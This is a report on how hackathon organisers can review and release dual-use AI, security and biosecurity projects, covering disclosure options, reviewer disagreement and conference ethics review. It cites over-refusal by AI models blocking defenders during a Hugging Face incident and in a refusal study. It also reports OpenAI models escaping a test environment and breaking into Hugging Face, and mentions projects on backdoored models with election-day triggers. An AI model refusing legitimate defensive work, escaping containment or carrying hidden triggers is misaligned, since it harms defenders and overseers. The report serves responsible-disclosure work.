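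The Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research replaces the 2024 policy and earlier ones dating back to 2012, according to the University of Michigan's *IBC Policies & Guidelines*. Federal funding agencies had 120 days, until mid-November, to explain how they would apply it. Any institution that receives federal money for life sciences must start following it within 180 days, by mid-January 2027. Michigan has told its researchers to keep using its existing questionnaire in the meantime.

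A student team at a university with this funding is probably covered, even if the contest receives no federal money. A team at a school or volunteer-run laboratory without such funding probably isn't, so two teams in the same contest could do identical work under different rules.

A university could also overlook a project that the policy covers. Michigan asks about dangerous research on the form that academics complete when they propose research for funding. Students who pay for a summer project with small donations might never have to submit that form. Michigan's guidance doesn't mention student contests, so a team there should ask the biosafety committee.

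Most iGEM projects are unlikely to need review under the new policy, because iGEM already bans the most dangerous pathogens. But rules about pathogens can miss other hazards. The Minnesota gene drive project involved no export-controlled material and none of the seven types of experiment that American experts had singled out for concern. At the time, no country had rules specifically for gene drives that iGEM could have used.

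iGEM requires teams to follow their national laws and their institution's rules as well as its own. Its rules therefore set a minimum standard for teams in countries with little regulation. A smaller contest could do the same, but should also ask each team who at its institution has approved the work, and send that person the project description.

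## Reviewing submissions and deciding what to release

iGEM's reviewers read each team's forms over several months, but a hackathon often has only a few days between the submission deadline and the publication of its projects. A short check can still fit into that time if the organiser recruits the reviewers beforehand. Some dangerous projects will get past them, and even experts disagree about the same project, so an organiser needs more options than publishing everything or nothing.

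### Apart Research's hackathons

Apart Research, a non-profit AI safety organisation, runs weekend research hackathons open to anyone. According to its *About* page, it has held more than 50, which produced over 1,700 projects. That is about 34 per event.

Some of these events ask for demonstrations of misuse. Apart's suggestions for a May 2024 hackathon on AI and democracy included training AI agents to skew opinion polls and building a language model with a hidden behaviour that starts on election day. In the announcement, *Demonstrate and evaluate risks from AI to society* (2024), Apart acknowledged that projects could be risky if people shared them irresponsibly. It promised to apply its Responsible Disclosure Policy, which covers all its events and research.

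The text of that policy is hard to find, if it is public at all, so entrants would have struggled to learn what Apart might hold back or for how long. Apart published some of the demonstrations. *Results from the AI x Democracy Research Sprint* links to the code for a project on models with hidden behaviours, and a judge praised the project's documentation. Publishing the code may well have been reasonable, since a weekend demonstration of a known problem probably adds little to what attackers can do. But outsiders can't tell whether anyone considered that risk before the code was published.

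The entry form for Apart Research's next event, the *Agent Attribution Hackathon* (2026), has a question about publication but none about misuse. The event is due to run from 11 to 13 December 2026. Entrants must submit a report and answer yes or no to "Are you interested in publishing this project?" Code, slides and a recording are optional. Entrants also accept separate terms, which may cover misuse.

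The question is worth asking because it gives a worried team an easy way to keep its project private. However, the answer only shows what the team wants. A team could answer no because it hopes to sell its tool, or yes because it has never thought about misuse. Teams also don't have to submit code, so reviewers could approve a harmless report while the team posts a harmful program elsewhere.

#### The 2026 biosecurity hackathon

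Apart took more precautions in April 2026, when it ran a three-day hackathon on AI and biosecurity with two British organisations, BlueDot Impact and Cambridge Biosecurity Hub. Much of the event was about DNA screening, which companies use to spot dangerous sequences in orders for synthetic DNA.

*The AI × Biosecurity Research Hackathon* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey and colleagues, 2026) described the event's safeguards shortly before it took place. The organisers had rejected proposed tracks that would directly stress-test biosafety measures. They planned to review every submission for information hazards before making it public, and to restrict any code or data that reviewers thought would make misuse easier. They also scheduled a session to teach participants about these hazards.

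CyberBio26's *Program*, from the workshop where the winners presented their work, reports that the competition had more than 85 submissions and 220 reviews by over 40 people, or between two and three reviews per project. The judges scored novelty, impact, rigour and clarity, but it isn't clear how many also looked for misuse.

The organisers don't appear to have published how many submissions they flagged, what they restricted or whether any team objected. If they flagged nothing, they may have chosen the tracks well, or the reviewers may have been too lenient.

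One of the three winning projects shows the limits of ruling out tracks. The team used AI-designed proteins to find weaknesses in several existing screening tools, then built their own screening model to address them. This seems close to the stress-testing that the organisers had wanted to avoid, but a permitted track on DNA screening left room for it. The published abstract gives an attacker little help because it doesn't name the tools or describe the proteins. The review may have led the team to omit these details, or they may not have had space for them.

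*Ideas for AI x Bio hackathon projects* (2026), by someone who works on a DNA-screening tool at the biosecurity organisation IBBIS, warned entrants that a team could spend the whole weekend on ways to disguise dangerous sequences and create more risk than it removed. The post asked any team that did this to tell the SBRC, a consortium that works on screening standards, before publishing. Its author had received reports of supposed weaknesses in screening that were of little use because nobody knew whether the disguised sequences would still work. A reviewer who isn't a biologist would find it hard to tell such a report from a serious one.

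A team can also show hazardous work to an audience before anyone has reviewed its written submission. This could have happened at the London site, where teams presented on the Sunday, according to BlueDot Impact's *AI x Bio Hackathon*. The hosts approved each registration, which kept the audience fairly small, but they did not require biosecurity experience. At such an event, a mentor could ask each team at lunchtime what it plans to show, and the organiser could ban filming until the review is over.

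### A review that fits into a weekend

Teams should fill in a risk form when they submit, before any of their code is public. The organiser can accept code through a private repository, which also makes mistakes easier to undo, because deleting a private GitHub repository deletes its forks too, while forks of a public repository survive.

The form should fit on one page. It could ask:

- What can the tool do as submitted, and how much skill does it take to run?
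- Did you try it on a product or safeguard that people rely on, and did it work?
- Who could fix the weakness, and have you told them?
- What is the most similar tool that is already public?
- What have you already put online, including slides, videos and logs?
- Is there any part that you would prefer not to publish?

A team shouldn't lose marks for answering honestly. The organiser can keep the form from the judges until they have finished scoring, and promise that a team whose code stays private can still win.

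For the first sort, one person spends about ten minutes on each submission, reading the form and report and looking through the code. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* is a useful guide to what to look for. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, gives developers advance notice of what it calls security vulnerabilities. These are reproducible problems that are widely agreed to be undesirable, could soon help someone do concrete harm, and have a feasible technical fix. A universal jailbreak can qualify, but most bad behaviour by AI models falls into a separate category of behavioural flaws.

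That definition covers flaws but not hacking agents, which no single fix can stop. The person doing the first sort therefore needs three options: publish the project, report a flaw to whoever can fix it, or send the project to an expert. Some projects will need both a flaw report and an expert review.

An AI model could summarise a long program for the reviewer, but its verdict shouldn't be final, because the submission might contain text that misleads the model. Sending details of an unfixed flaw to a commercial service could also break the contest's secrecy rules.

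Each flagged project then gets an hour of expert time, perhaps half an hour from each of two people. The experts can question the team, which is often faster than reading more code. One named person makes the decision and writes down the reasons in a few sentences, such as "We will publish the report now and the code on 1 March, because the attack still works on a product whose maker is preparing a fix." The team then knows what it may do and when, and the note doesn't show anyone else how to carry out the attack.

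A team that disagrees with the decision should have about a week to appeal to someone who had no part in it and doesn't work for a sponsor whose product the team attacked. The disputed material stays private until the appeal is over. Mentors and judges should also be able to appeal if they think the organiser is about to publish something dangerous.

### How long it takes and what it misses

Suppose a contest receives 100 submissions, three of which are of real concern. The first reader flags 80% of the concerning submissions and wrongly flags 10% of the rest.

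flagged projects = (3 × 0.8) + (97 × 0.1) = 2.4 + 9.7 = 12.1

About 12 projects go to the experts, and on average 2.4 of them are of real concern. The contest publishes another 0.6 projects of real concern, on average, without expert review. At ten minutes per submission and an hour per flagged project, the work takes 16.7 + 12.1 = 28.8 hours, or about six hours each for five people. Apart's 2024 hackathon had about two and a half days between the deadline and the awards, so a review of this size would have fitted in that time.

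The average of 0.6 missed projects makes the review sound more reliable than it is, because the chance of missing at least one of the three is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. Experts make mistakes too. If they recognise only 80% of the dangerous projects they see, they clear about 0.5 of the 2.4 that reach them, and the contest publishes about 1.1 of the original three on average.

About four in five flagged projects are harmless, and experts who keep seeing false alarms may start to approve everything. *Ideas for AI x Bio hackathon projects* raises the same concern about DNA screening, where too many alerts could cause staff to miss an important one.

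A second person could read every submission separately, and any project that either reader flags would go to the experts. The table below applies if the two readers are equally good and their mistakes are unrelated.

| | One reader | Two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Projects of concern flagged | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Projects of concern missed | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Harmless projects flagged | 9.7 | 18.4 |
| Chance of missing at least one project of concern | 49% | 12% |
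| Total hours | 29 | 55 |

In practice the second reader would help less than this, because two people with similar backgrounds tend to overlook the same things. Two security specialists might both pass a dangerous biology project. An organiser who can't find 55 hours could use a second reader only for the riskiest tracks, and choose someone from a different field than the first reader.

Ten minutes may also be too little time to review a submission. Ticong (2026) reported in *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood* that Apple limited the number of open reports in its bounty programme after unvalidated AI-generated findings filled its review queue. Hackathon teams can now submit thousands of lines of code that they haven't read. It would help to limit the length of reports and to require that a team member be available to answer questions after the deadline.

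### How much reviewers disagree

The 80% in the example rests on the assumption that people agree on which projects are of real concern. In *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, Greene, Alexanian and Palmer tested how much people agree. In 2021 they recruited 18 experts who had reviewed biology projects for possible misuse and 49 students who had recently taken part in iGEM. Each person independently assessed up to four past iGEM projects.

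The projects were borderline cases that had all raised some concern, but US policy would not have required a formal review of any of them. Eight to 11 experts assessed each project. They read four to eight pages about it, answered questions about its possible harms and benefits, and rated its risk from 1 to 5. They also considered eight possible measures, including extra training, controls on what the team communicates, and stopping the project.

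For two of the four projects, the experts' ratings covered four of the five possible scores. On average, two experts chosen at random agreed on only about five of the eight measures. Few experts wanted to change or stop a project, so pairs agreed on those two measures 81% of the time. They agreed on the other six 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses.

The experts' risk ratings varied about as much as the students', so experience didn't seem to produce consensus. The experts' estimates of how much current synthetic biology research had the potential for serious misuse ranged from 3% to 100%. But on average, they rated the four projects as less risky than the students did (2.3 against 2.9) and recommended fewer measures (2.4 against 3.6). If the same difference holds at hackathons, students doing a first sort would tend to flag too many projects, which is tolerable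 when experts read the flagged projects afterwards.

Greene and colleagues also calculated how often a panel would include no one who wanted to stop a project. Two of the eight experts who assessed a project on disease-carrying insects wanted to stop it. If a quarter of all experts would agree with them, a panel of five has a 24% chance (0.75⁵) of including no one who does. For a project on psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms, one expert in eight wanted to stop the work, and the chance on the same assumption is 51%. A single reviewer would let the two projects continue 75% and 88% of the time, respectively.

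These percentages are rough because they are based on eight experts per project, and nobody knows whether the dissenters were right. Reviewers at a contest may also disagree less than these experts did, because they normally discuss a project and can question the team, and because many submissions are more clearly safe or dangerous than these four. But the results are still relevant because the submissions that reach a contest's experts are the borderline ones.

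A contest with a single reviewer therefore relies partly on luck, because one expert might release a project that another would keep private. Experts and students were also divided over controls on communication, the measure closest to a decision about release, and supported them in 58 of the 100 assessments.

Some remedies take little effort. Greene and colleagues recommend that reviewers form their own opinions privately and share them before any discussion, so that a confident or senior person doesn't sway the rest. Reviewers should also write down what they think could go wrong and how. If one expert is worried about a laboratory accident and another about terrorism, an average of their scores would hide the difference. An organiser could also have all the reviewers assess the same two old projects before the event and discuss any large differences.

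Filling in a risk form may not make a team realise that its project is dangerous. The students in the study rated each project before and after answering the detailed questions, and their average rating hardly changed. The form is still useful for collecting facts that reviewers need.

When two experts still disagree, the organiser can choose a precaution mild enough to justify without deciding who is right. Delaying a program's release by three weeks harms the team much less than banning it permanently, and gives the organiser time to find a third opinion.

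### Five ways to release a project

#### Publish everything

Publishing is the right choice for most submissions. In the invented example, about 88 of the 100 projects pass the first sort, and publishing them lets other people check the work and build on it. The risk is that the reader wrongly passed one of them. The organiser can't undo the release once people have copied the code, as the developer of ARTEX found.

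Organisers shouldn't count on the website that hosts the code to stop a dangerous release, because taking code down can be unpopular. In March 2021, GitHub removed a researcher's exploit code for flaws in Microsoft Exchange, an email system, while attackers were breaking into Exchange servers around the world. Security researchers objected, partly because Microsoft owns GitHub. GitHub then consulted its users and rewrote its rules in June.

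GitHub's 2021 rules explicitly allow dual-use security tools and research on exploits and malware. They forbid using GitHub to directly support unlawful attacks that cause technical harm, for example by delivering malicious programs from it. If abuse of a dual-use tool is very widespread, GitHub may restrict access to the tool to disrupt an ongoing attack. It usually does this by requiring people to log in, and it removes content only as a last resort.

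GitHub's rules would normally allow a hacking agent from a contest. The rules make sense for a site that defenders also depend on, and GitHub could hardly examine every new project for marginal risk. But GitHub acts, if at all, after the abuse has started, so the organiser has to decide beforehand whether to release the agent.

#### Publish later

Delaying release works best when someone can use the time to fix a flaw. Trail of Bits' *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* gives a product's maker 90 days to issue a fix and sets publication of the details of the flaw for 30 days after the fix. Those 30 days give users time to install the fix before attackers can study the details.

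OpenAI's *Outbound Coordinated Disclosure Policy*, which covers flaws OpenAI finds in other organisations' software, does not commit it to strict publication dates, though it may publish in some cases, such as when the software's maker gives permission. This flexibility is considerate towards people who maintain software in their spare time, but it also takes some of the pressure off a company that would rather not fix the flaw. A hackathon is better off with a fixed date because its organisers may soon move on.

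Delaying a release is harder when many organisations share the same flaw, since the organiser has to tell more people and a leak becomes more likely. Moussouris (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, expects more disclosures involving several parties, because people with AI tools are now searching the same widely used code.

A fix may also be incomplete. Researchers led by Microsoft found that AI-designed sequences for toxic proteins could get past the screening tools that DNA companies use, and spent months on security patches. AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) reports that about 3% of the potentially dangerous sequences still got through. An organiser who waits for a complete fix in such a case might never publish. Deciding at the start how much improvement is enough would be more realistic.

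A delay for a hacking agent needs a different purpose, such as giving defenders time to learn how to detect it.

#### Publish the findings without the code

In the autumn of 2024, two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, demonstrated a system called I-XRAY in a video. It combined Meta's camera glasses with existing face-search and people-search services and a language model. The wearer could look at a stranger and soon receive that person's name and, in some cases, a home address and phone number. The students said they wanted to make people aware of what was already possible.

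I-XRAY's developers didn't release its code, but they published a description of the system and instructions for removing yourself from the search services it relied on. This warned the public and gave them a way to respond, without giving people who couldn't program a ready-made tool. I-XRAY doesn't seem to have been a contest entry, but a hackathon team could easily build something similar and would face the same choice about what to release.

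Even without the code, a competent programmer could have built another version, because the description named the services. There is no public count of how many people tried. Withholding code also achieves less now than in 2024, because AI coding agents can turn a clear description into a working program. To keep others from obtaining a tool, a team may now have to withhold parts of the method as well.

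A project's findings can be more dangerous than its code. Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder that sponsored one track of the April hackathon, wants at least 80% of DNA suppliers to screen their orders and customers by 2030. Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, add that disclosures should leave "enough uncertainty" that an attacker can't easily tell which suppliers might let an order through. Publishing a table of suppliers that failed a test would give an attacker that information even if the testing software stayed private.

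Some DNA screening researchers are less cautious. At the CyberBio26 workshop, researchers published detection rates for two named screening tools and released their tests so that others could repeat the evaluation and improve the tools. Customers need to know which tools work. A contest could publish the overall result, such as how many of the tested suppliers missed an order, and send each supplier its own score. It could name the suppliers later if they ignore the problem, although that would end the uncertainty that Sentinel Bio wants to preserve.

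#### Give access on request

With this option, the organiser publishes a description and shares the rest only with people who have a good reason to use it. Hugging Face lets the owner of a dataset or model approve or reject each request to download it. Sponsors of AI contests have withheld attack data from the public while sharing it with selected institutions, and a small event could do the same for one or two projects.

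Checking the applicants is the hard part. *Ideas for AI x Bio hackathon projects* lists among its project ideas a quick way to check whether a person belongs to the institution they name and whether an address is that institution's. If specialists in DNA screening still want better tools for this, a student organiser who has only email to work with will probably make mistakes.

Approved users can leak the material, and somebody has to keep answering requests for years. An existing specialist group may be better placed to manage access. CyberBio26 reports that the SBRC has drawn up agreements for sharing data about weaknesses in screening tools, and is setting up a permanent working group to coordinate the people who find them with the people who maintain the tools. This arrangement especially suits DNA screening, because the same weakness often affects several tools. A hackathon could pass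 a sensitive result to the SBRC instead of building its own scheme.

If researchers only want to know how well their own product resists the submitted attacks, the organiser can run the test for them, as the organisers of the Gray Swan agent contest do.

#### Publish nothing

Publishing nothing about a project makes sense when it would be useful mainly for causing harm and even a summary would show an attacker where to look. A working method for getting a dangerous sequence past most DNA suppliers might meet both conditions until the suppliers have dealt with the problem. The people who can fix it should still receive the details.

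Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the result is correct, and another team may waste a weekend repeating it or publish it without realising the danger. The students lose something they could show to an employer. A team that feels cheated has a reason to post the work on its own, and the organiser can do little about that unless the contest rules forbid it. A private letter describing the team's achievement in general terms, or an introduction to a company that can use the work, might make secrecy easier to accept.

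Copies held by the organiser and judges are also a risk. Dozens of judges may have downloaded the submission before anyone flagged it, and it may remain in a shared folder long after the event. The organiser should keep one encrypted copy with a named owner and a deletion date, and ask the judges to delete theirs.

An organiser who publishes nothing about a project can still publish figures on the review, such as how many submissions the reviewers read, how many they flagged, what the organiser did with each flagged project and how any appeals ended. At a small event even these figures could identify a team, so the organiser might combine them across a year's events. Apart has run more than 50 hackathons, so it could probably publish combined figures without identifying anyone. Other organisers could then use those figures instead of the invented numbers in the example.

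## Whether norms and review reduce harm, and what they cost

Reviewing contest entries can reduce harm only if it changes what contestants build or publish and that change makes a difference to attackers. There is some evidence that rules change submissions and publications, but almost none that they reduce harm.

Nobody appears to have measured the effects of norms or review at hackathons. The nearest equivalent is ethics review at academic conferences on machine learning and computer security. At most of these, technical reviewers flag papers that raise ethical concerns. Ethics reviewers then read the flagged papers and give advice, and the conference organizers decide whether to accept them.

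### Effects on what people submit

ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, publishes all its submissions and reviews, so outsiders can follow a flagged paper after the conference rejects it. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) found 2,498 flagged papers from 2022 to 2026, of which 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. They traced later versions of 446 of these and checked whether the authors had addressed the concern.

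| Change related to the flagged concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None visible | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly wording, such as a longer discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

The changes to methods and procedures included removing personal identifiers, adding safety tests and restricting access to data. Some of these papers would have changed anyway, and the study has no comparison group of papers without flags. But it leaves out projects that authors abandoned because of a flag, and papers that ICLR accepted after the authors fixed a problem. So the true effect of a flag could be larger or smaller than 17%.

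Nishi and colleagues also read the complete review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. Only three of the 25 researchers they invited agreed to an interview, and one of those three said peer reviews were "mostly to filter out papers".

Some researchers drop risky ideas before a reviewer sees them. In *Ethics in Computer Security Research*, Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) interviewed 24 security researchers. Several had given up projects because they couldn't find an ethical way to do them, including one who had wanted to recreate sophisticated attacks on a university network. These decisions suggest that norms can work without formal review, although people who volunteer for an interview about ethics probably care about it more than most.

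A compulsory rule can change submissions quickly. In 2025 USENIX Security, one of the four leading security conferences, began requiring an ethics section in every paper. *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Dralle and Mrowczynski, 2026) reports that the conference rejected over 20% of submissions in its first round that year, mainly because the section was missing. *An Analysis of the Peer Review Process in Security* (Doupé, 2025) quotes the conference's count of rejections for breaking any of its submission rules, which was 245 in the first round and 105 in the second, out of 2,385 submissions. Together, these numbers imply that the rejection rate fell to about 9% or less in the second round.

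Authors had evidently learned to include the ethics section, but it is less clear that they thought harder about ethics. More than half of the 20 people whom Hantke and colleagues interviewed said that writing such sections helped them reflect. Two junior researchers admitted copying text from other papers or getting a language model to write it. Organisers who make a risk form compulsory can expect nearly every team to fill it in, but a completed form is not evidence that a tool has become safer.

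### Effects on what is published

Ethics review rarely stops a paper. Reviewers for NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions (2.9%) in 2021, according to *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021). The conference rejected one on ethical grounds and required changes to eight others before accepting them. The share of papers flagged was 4.4% in 2022 and 3.8% in 2023, according to NeurIPS (2023).

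In 2021, NeurIPS accepted 16% of flagged papers, compared with 25.6% of all submissions. At the overall rate, it would have accepted about 25 more flagged papers, so the single rejection on ethical grounds explains very little of the gap. Some reviewers flagged papers because the results were poorly presented, and weak research probably explains more of the gap than ethics does.

A 2020 pilot had more effect, but on far fewer papers. NeurIPS sent its ethics advisers 13 papers that had both strong technical reviews and an ethics flag. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) reports that the conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised their impact statements or removed problematic data. NAACL, a conference on language technology, accepted seven papers conditionally in 2021. According to NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments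 on Ethics Review Process* (2021), most of the conditions were that authors clarify how they had handled research on people.

Rejection doesn't keep a paper private either. ICLR publishes the papers it rejects, and at least 24% of the flagged papers that it did not publish as accepted work also appeared elsewhere, based on the 446 later versions that Nishi and colleagues found. Two of Hantke and colleagues' interviewees were unconcerned because they thought papers at lesser venues have little influence and do little for a researcher's career. That is a reasonable view of academic papers, but an attacker has no reason to care whether a tool came from a prestigious event.

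Coordinated disclosure is a more promising example of a norm that affects publication. Sri Ramulu and colleagues examined all 1,154 papers published at the four leading security conferences in 2024 and found that 257 mentioned disclosing flaws. This shows that the practice is common, but not how many authors would have reported the flaws if no one had expected them to.

Conference rules can also push authors to publish more. USENIX says that for its 2026 security conference it will reject even accepted papers if their authors withhold code or data without a satisfactory reason. It gives zero-day exploits as an example of what authors may have grounds to withhold. A contest that awards points for open-source code could make a similar exception, so that teams don't lose points for keeping a dangerous component private.

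### How a conference differs from a weekend event

Conference reviewers flag papers for many problems besides misuse, including privacy, biased data and plagiarism. In 2021, NeurIPS reviewers flagged 52 papers for potentially inappropriate uses or effects, a category that includes human-rights concerns. The overall figures are therefore weak evidence of how reviewers would treat a hacking agent.

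Conferences also have more time than hackathons, which may have only two days. NeurIPS (2026) set aside two weeks for its main ethics review, followed by about three weeks for late cases, and asked each ethics reviewer to take up to five papers. Conference reviewers usually see a project after the research is complete, when any harm to the people studied has already happened. But most of the harm from an attack tool would come after its release, so even a late review could prevent it.

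Academics who want to publish again have a reason to learn a conference's rules. Hackathon contestants have less reason, because teams often split up after the weekend and many members may never enter another event. They also lose less by ignoring a reviewer, since they can still post their code online and show it to employers. If authors drop their concessions to reviewers once reviewers lose influence over them, contestants may do the same once they have collected their prizes, which is another reason to hold back part of a prize until the agreed release date.

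### Whether harm falls

No study appears to compare the harm from reviewed and unreviewed attack tools. iGEM's long record doesn't show whether its rules reduced harm, because nobody knows how many dangerous projects its teams would have attempted without them. Studies of software flaws suggest that the timing of publication affects when attacks begin, so a review that delays a release could plausibly prevent some early attacks. But neither body of evidence includes a measurement of the effect of review.

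Conferences have done little to test whether their norms and reviews reduce harm. One senior researcher told Hantke and colleagues that conference organisers "conduct a little too many experiments without evaluating them". NeurIPS has published some useful figures on its process. In 2021, for example, authors responded to 140 of 452 ethics reviews. Such figures measure participation, which could be high without reducing harm.

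Keeping work private could increase harm in some cases. Hantke and colleagues point out that other researchers may unknowingly repeat a harmful experiment if the first one is never published. An organiser can reduce this risk by publishing a short account of what went wrong, as long as it doesn't help attackers.

### What review costs

#### Reviewers' time and delay

NeurIPS recruited 105 ethics reviewers in 2021 and 396 in 2023. In 2022 it invited 328 people and 128 agreed, according to *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022). Careless flags created much of the work that year. Of 419 flagged papers in the main part of the conference, 115 had no specific concern marked, so the ethics organisers checked those 115 by hand and found no apparent ethical problem in 103.

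A contest can avoid most of that waste by requiring a written reason for every flag. It also has far fewer entries to review. The earlier example of 100 submissions needed only about 29 hours of work, but that is still a lot for student volunteers, who might do better to share a few trained reviewers with other events.

Delay can be more serious. One researcher told Sri Ramulu and colleagues that three-month waits for university ethics boards were common. But a contest can decide on a release without a university board, and it can review entries while the judges are scoring them, so only flagged projects need to wait. NeurIPS similarly ran its 2021 ethics review while authors were responding to their technical reviews.

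#### Discouraged newcomers

Extra rules might put off the people hackathons are good at attracting. USENIX's compulsory section was unpopular, and a conference organiser told Hantke and colleagues that "almost anyone I've talked to hates it". Junior researchers and people in theoretical fields were unsure what to write. But these complaints don't show how many people stopped submitting, and nobody seems to have counted the contestants who left an event because of a safety review.

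Many contestants drop out whether or not there is a review. HackerOne and the training company Hack The Box ran a ten-day contest in September 2025 on breaking AI safeguards. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports that 504 people registered, 217 solved at least one challenge and 72 solved all 11. An organiser who introduced a review and then saw the same share of entrants (57%) solve nothing might wrongly blame the review.

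Good guidance could make review helpful to newcomers. Hantke and colleagues' interviewees strongly supported teaching material for particular kinds of research, and several wanted real examples. A hackathon could show first-time contestants two completed risk forms, one for a harmless project and one for a project whose code the organiser kept private. Reading the forms would take a few minutes and would also teach contestants how to report a flaw.

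#### Work that moves elsewhere

A team that dislikes one contest's decision can enter the same project in another. This happens at conferences. One researcher told Hantke and colleagues about a paper that one leading security conference rejected on ethical grounds and another accepted. Different reviewers may miss the problem. In 2021, two NeurIPS committees separately assessed the same 882 papers. One flagged 23 and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists.

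Nishi and colleagues suggest requiring authors to disclose earlier ethics flags in confidence when they resubmit a paper. An independent reviewer could then review the concern without seeing the earlier verdict. Student leagues could adopt this by asking teams whether another event has restricted their project. Some teams would lie, and asking wouldn't stop anyone from posting code online, but it would identify restricted projects from honest teams that assume earlier restrictions don't apply at a new event.

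#### Secrecy that protects sponsors

A sponsor could call a flaw too dangerous to discuss when it is really just embarrassing. OpenAI's biology bounty imposes open-ended secrecy, which would make this hard to detect. There is no reliable count of such cases, and outsiders would struggle to produce one because the evidence is secret.

Concern about harm can protect companies even when no sponsor is involved. A researcher interviewed by Sri Ramulu and colleagues had studied companies' questionable marketing claims and, despite believing the findings were true, decided not to publish them because they would damage the companies' business.

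To protect users, the rules can let a sponsor delay publication of an attack's details, but not of the fact that a flaw exists. Someone who doesn't work for the sponsor should decide whether to extend the delay. NeurIPS lets researchers publish the ethics reviews of their accepted papers, and a contest could give teams a similar right once the reviewer has removed any dangerous details.

#### Defenders without tools

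The clearest recent example of this drawback involves safeguards on AI models, which restrict defenders much as withholding a tool does. In July 2026 the model-sharing site Hugging Face investigated a break-in by OpenAI models. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability with some safeguards turned down, and the models had escaped from the test environment. According to SANS, the intrusion lasted over a weekend before anyone noticed.

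Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked their requests, which contained large amounts of real attack data (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's Opus and Fable refused much of the work. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a downloadable Chinese model, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days.

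Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, tested three AI models on 2,390 requests from the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where students protect live systems from professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall and 34.3% of those about analysing malicious software. They refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they were defenders or had permission, compared with 11.6% of the rest. Removing those statements from the requests that contained them cut the refusal rate to 13.7%.

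These figures probably don't describe current models, because all three dated from 2024. Campbell and colleagues also counted vague answers and advice to consult a professional as refusals. But the Hugging Face case shows that the problem still existed in mid-2026. Organisers of a defence contest should try some typical requests on the sponsor's model before the event, and shouldn't assume that telling the model about the contest will help.

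Neither case shows that organisers should publish every attack tool. Hugging Face's staff needed a model that could read logs, and a hacking agent would have been of little use. They also had a good alternative, which kept the attackers' data and the passwords in it on their own computers. SANS advises defenders to set up a suitable model on their own machines before they need one.

The case is a strong argument that organisers who withhold a useful tool should give defenders some way to get it. Diana Kelley, head of security at Noma Security, said in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* that no leading AI company offered incident responders a verified way around its safeguards. A contest could do better by approving a few national response teams in advance and naming someone who can send them a restricted tool the same day.

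### Why misuse is hard to measure

As with the five attack tools discussed earlier, outsiders learn only of the misuse that security companies notice. It can take months for a tool to appear in an attack and longer for anyone to publish the case, so an organiser who checks after a few weeks will nearly always find nothing.

Comparing published tools with withheld ones would be misleading, because reviewers withhold the ones that worry them most. A fair test would randomly assign submissions to review or no review. The organiser would then have to publish some dangerous tools unreviewed, which many sponsors and universities would refuse to allow.

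Even a perfectly run trial would have to be enormous. Suppose attackers misuse one published tool in 200, and review halves that to one in 400. The usual formula for comparing two proportions is:

tools in each group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.005 and p₂ is 0.0025. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real halving. The trial would need about 9,400 tools in each group, or 18,800 altogether, which is 11 times the number of projects from all of Apart Research's hackathons. At these rates, attackers would misuse on average about 47 tools in one group and 23 or 24 in the other.

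The one-in-200 rate is invented, and the number of tools the trial needs depends heavily on it. Attackers adopted at least two of the 21 tools in Tencent's catalogue. If that were the normal rate and review halved it, the trial would need about 455 tools in each group. Even Tencent's two contests would supply only a small fraction of that. In the original one-in-200 example, the trial would need about 18,800 tools in each group if investigators noticed only half of all misuse.

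The calculation also gives every misused tool equal weight. One tool like ARTEX could do more harm than dozens that attackers try once and abandon, so a review that stopped only the worst tool might prevent most of the harm while barely changing the number of misused tools.

### Measures that give earlier answers

Organisers can collect other figures within a year. These can show whether a review is changing anything and what burden it imposes, though none of them measures harm directly.

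| Measure | How to count it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions changed or withdrawn | Compare each team's first plan with what it submits and releases | A team may withdraw a project and post it elsewhere |
| Copies made | Count forks and downloads after one month and six months | Defenders and students make copies too |
| Mentions in threat reports | Search for each tool's name and distinctive features twice a year | Attackers rename tools, and most tools will have no mentions |
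| Time to publication | Count the days from deadline to release, with flagged projects separate | A quick release may follow a careless review |
| Contestants who go on to safety research | Ask everyone who registered, one and two years later | People with that ambition may be more likely to enter and to reply |

Changes to submissions are probably the best place to start, because they happen often enough to study. The organiser should record what changed, as Nishi and colleagues did, so that adding a paragraph about ethics isn't counted the same as removing a dangerous feature. Searching online for withdrawn projects six months later also helps.

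A trial of this measure is realistic. Suppose 5% of teams normally decide to keep part of their project private, and an organiser wants to know whether a risk form raises that to 15%. By the same formula, the trial needs about 140 teams with the form and 140 without it, which would take eight or nine hackathons at 34 projects each. The organiser could still review every submission before release. Teams at the same event may discuss the form, so giving it to everyone at some events and nobody at others would make a cleaner comparison, but would take more events.

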